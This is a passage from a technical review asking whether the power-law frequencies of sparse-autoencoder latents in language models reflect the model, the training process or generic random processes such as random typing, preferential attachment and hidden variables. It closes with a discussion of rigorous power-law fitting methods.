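Much of this may be due to L0 rather than the design. Zhang and Wang reused training settings from other models for many of these SAEs, and they suspect that the Gated SAEs have a very high L0 because those settings were a poor match. In the median Gated SAE, the average latent fires on about 17% of tokens, so no latent can fire more than about six times as often as the average, which makes a steep power law impossible.

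The most common latents in BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs differ in frequency by about 25 percentage points, even though the SAEs have almost the same L0. A plausible reason is that a Matryoshka SAE's small inner dictionaries need broad latents to reconstruct anything well. If so, the head of the frequency curve partly reflects how the designer set up the loss.

Across SAEs, the median share of latents that fired more than 90% of the time was only 0.02% to 0.04%, or about three to seven latents in a dictionary of 16,384. The highest share was 10.18%, in a JumpReLU SAE.

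The lower end varies even more. On a sample of about 122,000 tokens, almost all latents in every design fired at least once. The share that fired on fewer than one token in 1,000 was near zero in the typical Gated SAE and ranged from 0% to about 80% in the others.

Zhang and Wang also measured how unevenly total activation, which combines frequency and strength, is spread over latents. In the median SAE, the top 3.3% of latents accounted for half of it, and the top 26.6% for nine-tenths. Under a pure Zipf law with 16,384 latents, the top 0.6% would account for half and the top 36% for nine-tenths. Real SAEs therefore seem flatter than Zipf's law at the top and steeper at the bottom, which matches the frequency curves of Ayonrinde and of Peter and Søgaard. The match is only rough, because the median covers dictionaries of different sizes.

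### Common latents that survive retraining

An SAE is supposed to be sparse, so latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens look suspicious. Some researchers have treated these dense latents as a training fault and tried to remove them with extra penalties. Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the SAE's training or from the model.

The researchers trained TopK SAEs on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. They then removed the directions of the dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. If training produced dense latents regardless of the activations, the new SAE should have had them too, but it had virtually none. As a control, they instead removed the directions of an equal number of less frequent latents, and an SAE trained on those activations still learned dense latents. Training for longer did not reduce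 the number of dense latents.

Because $k$ was the same in every run, the new SAE had exactly as many firings as the old one, but they were spread over latents that fire less often. A fixed number of firings therefore does not force an SAE to have dense latents, at least with these settings, and the dense part of the head depends on something in the model's activations.

Sun and colleagues also identified what many dense latents do. In the layer 25 SAE they studied most closely, 21 dense latents (20% of the total) promoted or suppressed next tokens starting with a particular letter. Another 40% were aligned with directions that have little direct effect on which token comes next. Setting one pair of these to a constant value lowered the model's uncertainty about its prediction. Other layers had dense latents that tracked the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph.

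Latents that fire on many tokens can track something real without having meaningful frequencies. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions around a midpoint. How often each one fires depends on where the SAE puts the midpoint and thresholds. For example, the model may well use distance from the start of a paragraph, which is a real quantity, but it has a value at every token, so there is no true frequency for the latents to match.

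Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy combinations of rarer features. The experiment is strong evidence that the head of the distribution is not purely an artifact, but it does not show that each dense latent is a separate concept.

### Rare latents that training probably creates

The strongest case for a training artifact is the ultralow density cluster, at the low-frequency end of the curve. In the replication of Bricken and colleagues' work, this cluster made up more than half the dictionary. Its latents shared an encoder direction, but their decoder directions, which determine what they add to the reconstruction, had little in common. Removing the whole cluster lowered a measure of reconstruction quality only from 92% to 91%.

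These latents may be useless and gradually dying. The L1 penalty pushes a latent to fire less, but only when it fires, so its decline slows as it fires less often. Its measured frequency would then depend mainly on when training stopped. The replication doesn't fully fit this explanation, because the rare latents began to fire more often late in training. Forcing the SAE's weights to be perpendicular to the shared direction did not eliminate rare latents, since a new group appeared with a different shared direction.

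A second training run found the same direction as the first, so something in the language model may determine which direction these latents share. But counting each latent as a rare concept would be a mistake. In a dictionary like this one, the lower half of the frequency curve provides almost no evidence about what the model represents.

### Could training create a power law?

Apart from the ultralow cluster, most of these mechanisms require frequencies that are already unequal. If every concept in Michaud and colleagues' model is equally common, each gets the same number of latents and the frequency curve is flat. Absorption moves firings from parents to children, but a parent is already more common than its children before any absorption.

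The toy experiments do not show equal features becoming unequal either. In Chanin and colleagues' first experiment, when the features occurred independently, each of the three equally common ones got a matching latent. This was an easy case because the SAE had exactly as many latents as there were features. Mencattini and colleagues trained an SAE with only three latents on four equally common concepts. It began with almost one concept per latent, but the latents increasingly mixed concepts as its error fell. This shows that a small dictionary can mix equally common concepts, but three latents are far too few to show a power law.

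Repeated splitting of latents is perhaps the best candidate for how training could create such a distribution. Suppose a growing dictionary keeps splitting latents in two, and each split divides the firings in random proportions. After many splits, a latent's frequency is the product of many random fractions, so frequencies can differ by factors of thousands even if the process began with a single broad latent and no differences between concepts. Such products tend towards a log-normal distribution, which can look much like a power law over a limited range of ranks.

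## The view that generic random processes are enough

Random splitting is one of several random processes that produce unequal frequencies, and some of the others produce Zipf's law exactly. On a fourth view, such processes are enough to explain the curve, which needs no special cause because many kinds of dictionary would produce something Zipf-like. Most of the mathematics comes from a long debate about word frequencies, and researchers have barely tested it on SAEs.

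Sampling noise, the simplest random process, is too weak to explain the measured frequency curves of latents. Piantadosi points out that even equally common words give a falling curve if their ranks and frequencies come from the same sample, because some words come up more often by chance. Suppose 32,768 latents each fire independently on one token in 256. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, each fires about 391 times, give or take 20, and the most active latent fires only about 1.5 times as often as the least active. Measured curves fall by factors of 14 to 250 between ranks 100 and 10,000 alone.

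### Random typing

In 1957 the psychologist George Miller described a typist who hits keys at random, including the space bar, and showed that the frequencies of the resulting "words" follow a power law. *Two Universality Properties Associated with the Monkey Model of Zipf's Law* (Perline and Perline, 2015) traces the idea to Benoit Mandelbrot's work earlier that decade.

Suppose the typewriter has $M$ letters. The typist hits the space bar with probability $q$ and each letter with probability $(1-q)/M$. A word is whatever comes before the next space, so the probability of one particular word with $L$ letters is

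$$p_L = q\left(\frac{1-q}{M}\right)^L$$

There are $M^L$ words of that length, and each is rarer than every shorter word. The last of them therefore has rank $1 + M + \dots + M^L$, which is roughly proportional to $M^L$. Turning this around, a word at rank $r$ has a length of about $\ln r / \ln M$, plus a constant. Putting that length into the formula for $p_L$ gives

$$p(r) \propto \left(\frac{1-q}{M}\right)^{\ln r/\ln M} = r^{-s}, \qquad s = 1 - \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln M}$$

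Miller used 26 letters and a space probability of 0.18, which is about right for English. These values give an $s$ of about 1.06. The table shows how this works and includes the empty word, which the typist produces by hitting the space bar twice in a row.

| Letters | Different words | Ranks | Probability of each word | Share of all words typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 1 | 26 | 2–27 | 0.57% | 14.8% |
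| 2 | 676 | 28–703 | 0.018% | 12.1% |
| 3 | 17,576 | 704–18,279 | 0.00056% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 456,976 | 18,280–475,255 | 0.000018% | 8.1% |

Each extra letter multiplies the number of possible words by 26 and makes each word about 32 times as rare. Mandelbrot called this pattern "compensation between two exponentials". The exponent is close to 1 because the two factors are close, and they differ only because some words end before the next letter. All words of the same length are equally common, so the curve is a staircase, and the power law describes its overall slope.

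The exponent does not depend much on the number of letters or the probability of a space. With 20 to 50 letters and a space probability of 0.1 to 0.3, it stays between 1.03 and 1.12. If all 27 keys (26 letters and a space) are equally likely, it is 1.01.

Published formulas can look inconsistent because the symbols change meaning. For example, *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (Berman, 2025) uses $q$ for the probability of a space in the main text and for the probability of a letter in the appendix, but the exponent is the same in both.

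### Letters with different probabilities

Letters in real text are not equally common, which makes the mathematics harder. Conrad and Mitzenmacher gave the first fully rigorous proof for this case in 2004, using analytic number theory. *The Zipf law for random texts with unequal probabilities of occurrence* (Bochkarev and Lerner, 2012) gives a shorter proof.

Their main step is a way of counting words. Leave out the final space, and let $N(p)$ be the number of words with probability at least $p$. Every word except the empty one starts with some letter. If that letter has probability $p_i$, the rest of the word must have probability at least $p/p_i$. Adding up the possible first letters gives

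$$N(p) = 1 + \sum_i N(p/p_i)$$

For small $p$, the solution grows like $p^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ satisfies $\sum_i p_i^{\gamma} = 1$. Since $N(p)$ is the rank of a word with probability $p$, the rank exponent is $s = 1/\gamma$. The letter probabilities sum to less than 1, so $\gamma < 1$ and $s > 1$.

Making the letter probabilities unequal may change the exponent $s$ very little. If a typewriter has two letters and a space with probability 0.2, $s$ is about 1.33 when the letters have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and about 1.32 when both have probability 0.4. Unequal probabilities do smooth out the staircase in the rank-frequency plot, because a long word made of common letters can be more frequent than a short word made of rare ones.

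With a large alphabet, almost any set of letter probabilities gives an exponent near 1. In *The Random Division of the Unit Interval and the Approximate -1 Exponent*, Perline (2015) set the probabilities to the lengths of the pieces of a stick broken at random points. He proved that the exponent approaches 1 as the number of letters grows, for a broad range of ways to choose the points. In his simulations with 26 letters, the slope was already close to $-1$.

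Independence between letters matters more. If each letter's probability depends on the letter before it, the typist may produce a power law or something weaker, depending on which letters can follow which.

### Objections from linguistics

Random typing fails badly as an account of how people produce words. One problem is that the number of different words in the random model grows exponentially with length. Manin (2007), in *Zipf's Law and Avoidance of Excessive Synonymy*, counted the words in a Russian frequency dictionary and in *War and Peace*, and found that the number first rises with length and then falls.

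Random text also repeats its longer words far less often than English does. With Miller's settings, about 55% of the non-empty words in a random text have four or more letters. By a formula from Berman, a particular four-letter word would appear an average of 0.03 times in a million characters, so few words of four or more letters would appear twice. In English, "that" and "with" appear thousands of times in a text of that length.

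*Entropy Estimation Using a Linguistic Zipf–Mandelbrot–Li Model for Natural Sequences* reports that Howes criticised Miller's model in 1968 for ranking words strictly by length. If letters have different probabilities, a longer word can be more common than a shorter one. But a word's frequency then depends only on which letters it contains, so "dog" and "god" must still be equally common.

*Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution* (Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg, 2010) compares the rank-frequency curves of ten English works, from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* to *Ulysses*, with those of random texts containing the same number of words. In some random texts all characters were equally likely, in some the space had its own probability, and in others each letter did. One version took its letter frequencies from the book it was compared with.

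Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg measured the number of different words, the average rank and the spread of ranks in each text. Every measurement on a real book was at least 36.8 standard deviations from the average for the random texts. A gap that large has a probability of less than 1 in 1,300, whatever the shape of the distribution. For most settings of the random process, the real book had a smaller vocabulary than the random texts. They acknowledge that other settings might fit better, but doubt anyone will find them, because writers take most words ready-made from memory instead of assembling them letter by letter.

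The test rules out an exact match, a demanding standard for long texts. Piantadosi found that English word frequencies also deviate systematically from the Zipf-Mandelbrot curve, even among the most common words. The result is therefore strong evidence against random typing as the source of real words, but weaker evidence against the idea that simple random processes could produce a roughly similar curve.

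Piantadosi's evidence about word meaning is harder for a purely random account to explain, because random typing that ignores meaning could not produce the patterns he reports. Across 17 languages from six families, common words for the same basic meanings tend to have similar frequencies. The average correlation between log frequencies has an $R^2$ of 0.53. In English, Russian and Italian, the frequencies of number words fall roughly as the inverse square of the number, although the words look different.

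The frequencies of names for months, planets and chemical elements are also roughly Zipfian. The world largely determines which of these things need names, so the pattern cannot come just from how a language divides up its meanings. Slang words for the same thing have similar frequency curves, which shows that meaning isn't the only influence on frequency.

Piantadosi asked 25 people to write a story of at least 2,000 words about eight alien creatures. He supplied invented names, such as Wug and Plit, and gave no reason to prefer any of them. The name frequencies were still roughly Zipfian when he combined the counts for each writer's most used name, then for each writer's second most used name, and so on. Random typing can't be the explanation, since nobody was making up the names letter by letter. The creatures also started out equally important, so the writers must have created the inequality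 as they wrote. The experiment can't show an exact power law, because it used only eight names and averaged over many people.

### What random typing still shows

Altmann (2024), in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, treats random typing as a null model that shows what a process without meaning or grammar can produce. It can therefore be useful without describing real language. Berman similarly argues that language models will reproduce Zipf-like token frequencies if they match the basic statistics of their training text, so those frequencies are not evidence of understanding.

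Piantadosi split ordinary text at the letter "e" instead of at spaces. The resulting fragments have no linguistic significance, but their frequencies still roughly follow a power law.

If processes with and without structure can both produce the curve, then the curve alone cannot prove that structure is present or absent. Manin makes a similar point about language. Even if Zipf's law turns out to be uninteresting there, random typing cannot establish that, because real words do not arise that way.

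Manin also gives a model in which the same arithmetic works with meanings instead of letters. One word covers the whole range of possible meanings, two words cover half of it each, four cover a quarter each, and so on. If a word's frequency is proportional to how much it covers, the word at rank $k$ has frequency

$$f(k) \propto 2^{-\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor}$$

where the brackets round down to a whole number. This is a staircase with an overall slope of $-1$. It has the same kind of curve as random typing, but here every step has a meaning, from general words such as "thing" down to specific ones such as "rose".

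Mandelbrot himself seems to have moved between these interpretations. According to the linguist Pierre Guiraud, whom Manin cites, Mandelbrot first stated his model in terms of hypothetical units of thought and later in terms of letters.

### A tree of latents

Manin's tree is easy to apply to a dictionary. Unless a source is named, the reasoning in this part and the next applies known mathematics to SAEs and is not a published result.

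Suppose one latent fires on every token. It has $m$ children, which fire only where it fires and divide its firings equally, without overlap. Each child has $m$ children of its own, and so on. Level $L$ then has $m^L$ latents, each firing on a share $m^{-L}$ of tokens. The rank $r$ of these latents is proportional to $m^L$, so their frequency is proportional to $1/r$, and the exponent $s$ is 1.

The calculation does not depend on what the latents respond to. The frequency curve would be the same whether the children of a punctuation latent split its tokens into commas, periods and question marks or split them at random.

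Each level contributes exactly 1 to L0, because one latent at each level fires on every token. With $m = 2$, a tree of 15 levels has 32,767 latents and an L0 of 15. A higher L0 would require several trees side by side, and this also flattens the top of the curve. For $n$ trees with $m = 2$, the frequency at rank $r$ always satisfies

$$\frac{n}{r+n} < f(r) \le \frac{2n}{r+n}$$

Apart from steps of at most a factor of two, this is a Zipf-Mandelbrot curve with $s = 1$ and an offset equal to the number of trees. Seven trees would give an offset of 7, close to the 6.8 that Ayonrinde fitted. The match shows that even the flattened top needs no special explanation. It is not evidence for seven trees, because the number of trees can be chosen to fit any offset.

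Children do not have to divide up the parent's firings perfectly. Let $c$ be the average number of children that fire when their parent does. Each child then fires $c/m$ times as often as its parent, and the same calculation gives

$$s = 1 - \frac{\ln c}{\ln m}$$

Random typing is the case $m = M$ and $c = 1 - q$, because a string of letters continues with another letter with probability $1-q$. If some of the parent's firings have no matching child, $c$ is below 1 and the curve is steeper than Zipf's law. If children overlap, $c$ is above 1 and the curve is shallower. With ten children per latent, the published exponents would require these values:

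| Rank exponent $s$ | Children firing per firing of the parent, $c$ |
|---|---|
| 1.20 | 0.63 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.74 | 1.8 |
| 0.57 | 2.7 |

Overlap is quite plausible, since many latents can fire on one token. But because a tree can reproduce every published exponent, a fit to the curve does not test whether the latents form a tree unless someone measures $c$ independently.

Some latents in real dictionaries are nested, including some of the pairs Zhang and Wang compared, but this is far from showing a complete tree. An SAE also learns all its latents together rather than level by level, so the tree can at best describe the finished dictionary, not how training produced it.

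### Unequal splits and varying depth

The tree gives Zipf's law only if latents at every level remain in the dictionary. Feature splitting can replace a latent with more specific ones, so that only the latents at the ends of the branches remain. If every branch has split the same number of times into equal parts, these latents all fire equally often and the rank-frequency curve is flat.

Now suppose the splits are unequal, with one child getting 70% of its parent's firings and the other 30%. After 15 rounds of splitting, there are 32,768 latents. Their frequencies are roughly log-normal, because the logarithm of each frequency is a sum of 15 terms, and such sums have a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

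On that approximation, the average rank exponent is about 0.5 between ranks 10 and 100, 0.6 between 100 and 1,000, 1.0 between 1,000 and 10,000, and 2.8 between 10,000 and 30,000. The curves for real latents look very similar, with a shallow head and a steep drop at the end. A straight line from rank 100 to rank 10,000 would have an exponent of about 0.8, close to the 0.74 that Michaud and colleagues measured for the smaller of their two SAEs.

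A power law returns if branches stop splitting at different depths. Suppose each latent has a 90% chance of splitting into two equal parts and otherwise stops splitting. Each level then has 1.8 times as many stopped latents as the level before, each with half the frequency. The rank exponent is therefore $\ln 2 / \ln 1.8$, or about 1.18. With 70/30 splits it is about 1.20, so the exponent depends little on how unequal the shares are. Lowering the chance of splitting to 75% has a much larger effect, raising the exponent for equal splits to about 1.7.

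Reed and Hughes (2002) proved a general version of this result, which Perline and Perline describe. They considered quantities that grow exponentially on average and that an observer stops, or looks at, after a random time. For the simplest case, let a quantity grow as $x = e^{gt}$, and let the chance that it is still growing at time $t$ be $e^{-ht}$. Then

$$P(X > x) = P\left(t > \frac{\ln x}{g}\right) = x^{-h/g}$$

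This is a power law with rank exponent $s = g/h$. Reed and Hughes showed that similar results hold when the growth itself is random, and offered this as a reason power laws are so common in nature.

In a dictionary of limited size, a combination of a power law and a log-normal seems more likely. Perline and Perline studied random typing with unequal letter probabilities and a maximum word length. With at most four letters, there are 475,255 possible words. The most common 100,000 or so still follow a power law, but further down the curve bends and the distribution looks log-normal. The bend appears because the limit removes long words made of common letters, which would otherwise have filled the lower ranks. If a tree of latents keeps all its levels but has a maximum depth, its frequency curve should also drop at the bottom, much like Ayonrinde's curve and Peter and Søgaard's.

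The bend can be easy to miss. In Perline and Perline's example, the part that follows a power law accounts for 97.4% of the total probability, so a sample of ordinary size would contain few words from the rest. They also give the example of city populations. In 1913, Felix Auerbach found a power law in the populations of the 94 largest German cities, but a later study of 25,359 places in the United States found that most of the distribution was close to log-normal. An SAE study that leaves out dead latents, or fits only the middle ranks, could also miss the bend.

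### Reuse and narrowing

In 1955, Herbert Simon proposed a form of preferential attachment in which a writer produces a text one word at a time. With a small probability $\nu$, the next word is new. Otherwise, it is a copy of a word chosen at random from the text so far, so common words are more likely to be copied.

At time $t$, a word's count $n$ grows at the rate $(1-\nu)n/t$, so it is proportional to $(t/t_0)^{1-\nu}$, where $t_0$ is when the word first appeared. New words arrive at a constant rate, so the $r$th word appears at a time proportional to $r$. Its final count is therefore proportional to $r^{-(1-\nu)}$, which gives the exponent $s = 1 - \nu$. When new words are rare, $s$ is close to 1, as in Zipf's law.

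Manin checked these assumptions in *War and Peace*. The probability of repeating a word was roughly as Simon assumed, except for the most and least common words. But the rate of new words fell as the book went on, roughly as the number of words so far to the power $-0.4$, rather than staying constant. Altmann notes that a falling rate of new words makes the exponent larger than 1.

Manin's main objection is that Simon's process makes a word's frequency an accident of history, whereas most rare words are rare because people seldom need them. Altmann similarly points out that the most common words are the same in almost every English text, which would not happen if each text were a fresh run of the process.

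If some SAE latents became common only because they had a lucky start, retraining from a different random start should make latents for different things common. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that some latents reappear after retraining, so luck cannot explain everything about them. Simon's process also needs a steady supply of new items, which a dictionary of fixed size lacks. For the process to produce an exponent of 0.74, about a quarter of all firings would have to come from latents that had never fired before.

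*Understanding scaling through history-dependent processes with collapsing sample space* (Corominas-Murtra, Hanel and Thurner, 2015) describes a process that needs neither copying nor growth. The process can be pictured as a ball on a staircase with steps numbered from 1 at the bottom to $N$ at the top. The ball starts at the top and keeps jumping to a random lower step until it reaches the bottom, then returns to the top and starts again.

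On each trip, the first time the ball lands on step $i$ or lower, it is equally likely to land on any of those $i$ steps. It therefore lands on step $i$ with probability exactly $1/i$, so ranking the steps by how often the ball visits them gives Zipf's law with $s = 1$.

The staircase stands for any process in which each choice narrows the next, as the opening words of a sentence limit how it can continue. The latents on a token could work this way, going from "punctuation" to "comma" to "comma in a list of names". If each trip down the staircase were a token and each step a latent, a dictionary of 32,768 latents would have an L0 of about 11, which is also the limit for any pure Zipf curve of that width. Many SAEs have a much higher L0, so they would again need several such processes at once. The comparison is also loose because an SAE computes its latents together, not one after another.

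### Hidden variables and whole patterns

Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta's *Zipf's Law and Criticality in Multivariate Data without Fine-Tuning* (2014) and Aitchison, Corradi and Latham's *Zipf's Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables* (2016) show that Zipf's law can arise when an unobserved variable affects all the units in a system. For cells in the eye, one such variable is the brightness of the scene. These papers, from neuroscience and physics, seem especially relevant because they are about many units that are active together.

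The reason is again that two exponentials balance. At a fixed value of the hidden variable, a large group of units mostly produces patterns that are about equally likely. If there are $e^{H}$ of these typical patterns, each has a probability of about $e^{-H}$. $H$ changes with the hidden variable, but the number of patterns times the probability of each stays roughly constant. Rank times frequency is then roughly constant too, which is Zipf's law.

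A small example makes this concrete. Take 20 units that are each active with probability $h$, independently of one another, and let $h$ vary evenly between 0 and 1. The probability of a particular pattern with $k$ active units is

$$\int_0^1 h^k (1-h)^{20-k}\,dh = \frac{1}{21\binom{20}{k}}$$

There are $\binom{20}{k}$ patterns with $k$ active units, so every value of $k$ has the same total probability, $1/21$. The ranking has 1,048,576 patterns. At the last rank in each group of equally frequent patterns, rank times frequency rises only from about 0.10 for the most frequent group to 0.27 for the least frequent, while the frequencies fall by a factor of almost 200,000.

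But each of the 20 units is active exactly half the time, so a ranking of units by frequency would be flat, even though the ranking of patterns is close to Zipf's law. The SAE curves in this debate rank single latents, so the result does not explain them. Applying it to SAEs would require counting how often each set of latents fires together, and with dozens of active latents chosen from thousands, very few sets would occur twice.

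Hidden variables can still matter for single items. Aitchison and colleagues apply their argument to words, with part of speech as the hidden variable. Piantadosi finds that word frequencies follow different curves for different parts of speech, and suggests that some of the overall fit comes from pooling them. A dictionary also pools different kinds of latents, such as those for position, single words and broad topics. With large patterns, the number of possible patterns automatically balances their probabilities, but nothing guarantees that balance between a few kinds of latent. Pooling would therefore make the frequencies more varied without necessarily producing a power law.

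### Could Zipf's law be a sign of learning?

By contrast, Matteo Marsili and colleagues argue that we should expect Zipf's law from a representation that captures as much as possible from limited data. Their series of papers on this includes *On Sampling and Modeling Complex Systems* (2013) and *Statistical Criticality Arises in Most Informative Representations* (2019).

Suppose a representation assigns each observation to one of many states. The entropy of the states, which Marsili and colleagues call resolution, is one measure of how detailed the representation is. Resolution is highest when every observation has its own state, but then the representation captures nothing that any two observations have in common.

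They therefore add a second measure, called relevance. If two states occur equally often, their counts don't distinguish them. Relevance is the entropy of the counts, which measures how uncertain one is about how common an observation's state is. It is zero when all states are equally common, including when every observation has its own state.

Let $w_n$ be the share of observations in states that occur exactly $n$ times, out of $N$ observations. Then

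$$\text{resolution} = -\sum_n w_n \ln\frac{n}{N}, \qquad \text{relevance} = -\sum_n w_n \ln w_n$$

The best compromise maximises relevance plus $\mu$ times resolution, where $\mu$ is the weight given to resolution. If the counts can vary freely, the solution is $w_n \propto n^{-\mu}$. The number of states with count $n$ is proportional to $w_n/n$, so it falls as $n^{-(1+\mu)}$. In the terms used for latents, the density exponent is $1 + \mu$ and the rank exponent is $s = 1/\mu$.

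Zipf's law is the case $\mu = 1$, where the sum of resolution and relevance is highest. At that point, giving up a small amount of resolution gains an equal amount of relevance. For $s$ below 1, the gain is larger than the loss, so a coarser representation would raise the sum. For $s$ above 1, a coarser representation would lower it.

If this applied to SAEs, an exponent near 1 might indicate a good dictionary rather than a meaningless statistical effect. But the argument only works if each observation is in exactly one state, and most SAEs have many latents active on each token. It would apply to a TopK SAE with $k = 1$, or to the whole patterns of latents considered above. The usual training loss also rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, not relevance, so we have no direct reason to expect training to find this optimum.

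A high relevance score also does not prove that a representation is informative, because the score depends only on the counts. Replacing each distinct word in a novel with its own random string of letters would leave both resolution and relevance unchanged. A long enough text from Miller's random typist, with an exponent of 1.06, would also be close to the optimum.

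## Whether the frequencies follow a power law at all

Random splitting gives latent frequencies a roughly log-normal distribution if every branch splits equally often, and a power law if some branches stop early. Telling the two shapes apart would therefore help in choosing between explanations, but the published fits do not show which shape is right. Ayonrinde supports the power-law fit with $R^2$, as do Peter and Søgaard. Michaud and colleagues give only slopes and qualify their discussion of concept frequencies with "assuming it's even a power law".

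The calculations about latents below apply standard formulas to the published figures, and they are not published results unless they carry a source's name.

### Why a straight line is weak evidence

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in log frequency that a fitted line accounts for, so a perfect line scores 1. Ranked frequencies can only fall or stay level, so almost any set of them gives a respectable score. If a latent's firing frequency is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, which is nothing like a power law, a straight line fitted to the ranked curve on logarithmic axes still has an $R^2$ of about 0.42. The figure is about 0.61 for an exponential distribution and about 0.82 for a log-normal.

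Leaving out the ends of the curve raises $R^2$. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents with log-normal frequencies, a line fitted between ranks 100 and 10,000 has an $R^2$ of about 0.96, regardless of the distribution's width.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, point out that a low $R^2$ can count against a power law, but a high one is hardly evidence for it. Peter and Søgaard's values of 0.868 to 0.887 are low enough to count against one. If their latents had followed a power law over the fitted ranks, only counting noise would have lowered $R^2$, and with at least 25 or so firings per latent, it would have done so by no more than about 0.05. The curve must therefore bend somewhere in the range they fitted, which agrees with the steep fall they describe among the rarest latents.

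Ayonrinde's $R^2$ of 0.996 between ranks 100 and 20,000 is stronger evidence for a power law. With an offset of only 6.8, his fitted curve is almost straight over those ranks. If his dictionary had 32,768 latents and he calculated $R^2$ on logarithms, a straight line fitted to log-normal frequencies would have had an $R^2$ of about 0.96. The frequencies of his latents may therefore be close to a power law in the middle of the ranking. An $R^2$ calculated on raw counts would be much weaker evidence, because it depends almost entirely on the most common latents.

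The error bars on a fitted slope are also unreliable. Ordinary regression assumes that the errors at different points are independent, but a latent's rank depends on how many latents fire more often, so neighbouring points on the curve share most of their errors. Clauset and colleagues drew 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with a density exponent of 2.5. Regression on the ranked values gave an exponent of 2.570 with a standard error of 0.006, which is more than 11 standard errors from the true value. Regression on a histogram of the same numbers gave about 1.5. In *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* (2004), Goldstein, Morris and Yen had already warned that such fits can be "grossly erroneous".

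### The standard procedure

Clauset and colleagues replace the straight-line fit with a procedure that estimates the exponent, tests whether a power law is plausible, and compares the power law with other distributions. For SAEs, each latent's firing frequency would be one observation.

**Estimating the exponent.** Suppose $n$ latents have frequencies of at least $f_{min}$, and the density above that point is proportional to $f^{-a}$. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of $a$ that makes the observed frequencies most probable:

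$$\hat{a} = 1 + n\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{f_i}{f_{min}}\right]^{-1}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\hat{a}-1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Since $a = 1 + 1/s$, the estimate of the rank exponent is simply an average:

$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{f_i}{f_{min}}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\hat{s}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 10,000 latents and an exponent of 0.74, the standard error is about 0.007. Frequencies come from counts, which are whole numbers, so the exact estimate requires solving an equation numerically. A good approximation is to use counts in the first formula and subtract one half from the smallest count included. Clauset and colleagues found this accurate to about 1% when the smallest count was 6 or more.

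**Choosing the cutoff.** Few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range, so the fit should start at some minimum. If the minimum is too low, the fit includes data that do not follow the law, and if it is too high, the fit wastes data. For each possible cutoff, one fits the exponent and calculates the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance,

$$D = \max_{f \ge f_{min}} |S(f) - P(f)|$$

where $S(f)$ is the share of the included latents with frequencies up to $f$, and $P(f)$ is the share that the fitted law predicts. The best cutoff is the one with the smallest $D$. In a deliberately difficult test, Clauset and colleagues needed about 1,000 observations above the true cutoff for good results.

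Even data drawn from a true power law never match the formula exactly, so testing the fit requires knowing how large a mismatch chance can produce. To estimate this, one generates artificial data sets of the same size as the real one. Each artificial value is drawn from the fitted power law with probability equal to the share of real values above the cutoff. Otherwise it is a copy of a randomly chosen real value from below the cutoff. One then repeats the entire fit on each artificial set, including the choice of cutoff, and records the mismatch $D$.

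The p-value is the share of artificial data sets that fit worse than the real data. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less. About 2,500 artificial sets give a p-value accurate to roughly 0.01. A high p-value does not confirm the power law, since another distribution may fit just as well and the sample may be too small to rule out any distribution.

**Comparing rivals.** The last step compares the power law with a log-normal, an exponential, a stretched exponential and a power law with an exponential cutoff, each fitted to the same values. If the two fitted densities are $p_1$ and $p_2$, each latent contributes the logarithm of their ratio at its own frequency. The sum of these terms, called the log-likelihood ratio, measures which density fits better:

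$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_1(f_i)}{p_2(f_i)}$$

A positive $\mathcal{R}$ favours the first distribution and a negative one the second, but a value near zero could have either sign by chance. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the individual terms, the probability of a ratio at least this far from zero when neither distribution is better is

$$p = \mathrm{erfc}\left(\frac{|\mathcal{R}|}{\sigma\sqrt{2n}}\right)$$

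where erfc is the complementary error function, which gives the area in the tails of a bell curve. If $p$ is above 0.1, the data favour neither. The power law with an exponential cutoff needs a slightly different test, because it contains the pure power law as a special case and can never fit worse.

Clauset and colleagues applied these methods to 24 data sets that people had thought might follow power laws. Seventeen passed the plausibility test, but they considered the case truly convincing for only one, the word counts in *Moby Dick*. Its density exponent was 1.95, which corresponds to $s$ of about 1.05. Even this fit covered only the words that occurred at least seven times, about 2,960 of the 18,855 different words. The likelihood ratio slightly favoured the power law over a log-normal, but with a p-value of 0.69, the test could not distinguish between them. The test ruled out the log-normal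 for only one of the 24 data sets.

The procedure needs a small change for latents, because an ordinary power law has no upper limit and would give some artificial latents frequencies above 100%. A bounded version avoids this:

$$p(f) = \frac{(a-1)\,f^{-a}}{f_{min}^{\,1-a} - f_{max}^{\,1-a}}, \qquad f_{min} \le f \le f_{max}$$

This version also allows for the flattened top of a Zipf-Mandelbrot curve.

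### A log-normal with the same slopes

Many other curves could also fit the Gemma Scope data, because the slopes of 0.74 and 0.57 cover only a 30-fold and a 14-fold range of frequency. The power law for *Moby Dick* covers counts from 7 to 14,086, which is about a 2,000-fold range.

For a log-normal distribution, the latent at rank $r$ in a dictionary of $N$ has a frequency given by

$$\ln f(r) \approx \mu + \sigma\, z(r/N)$$

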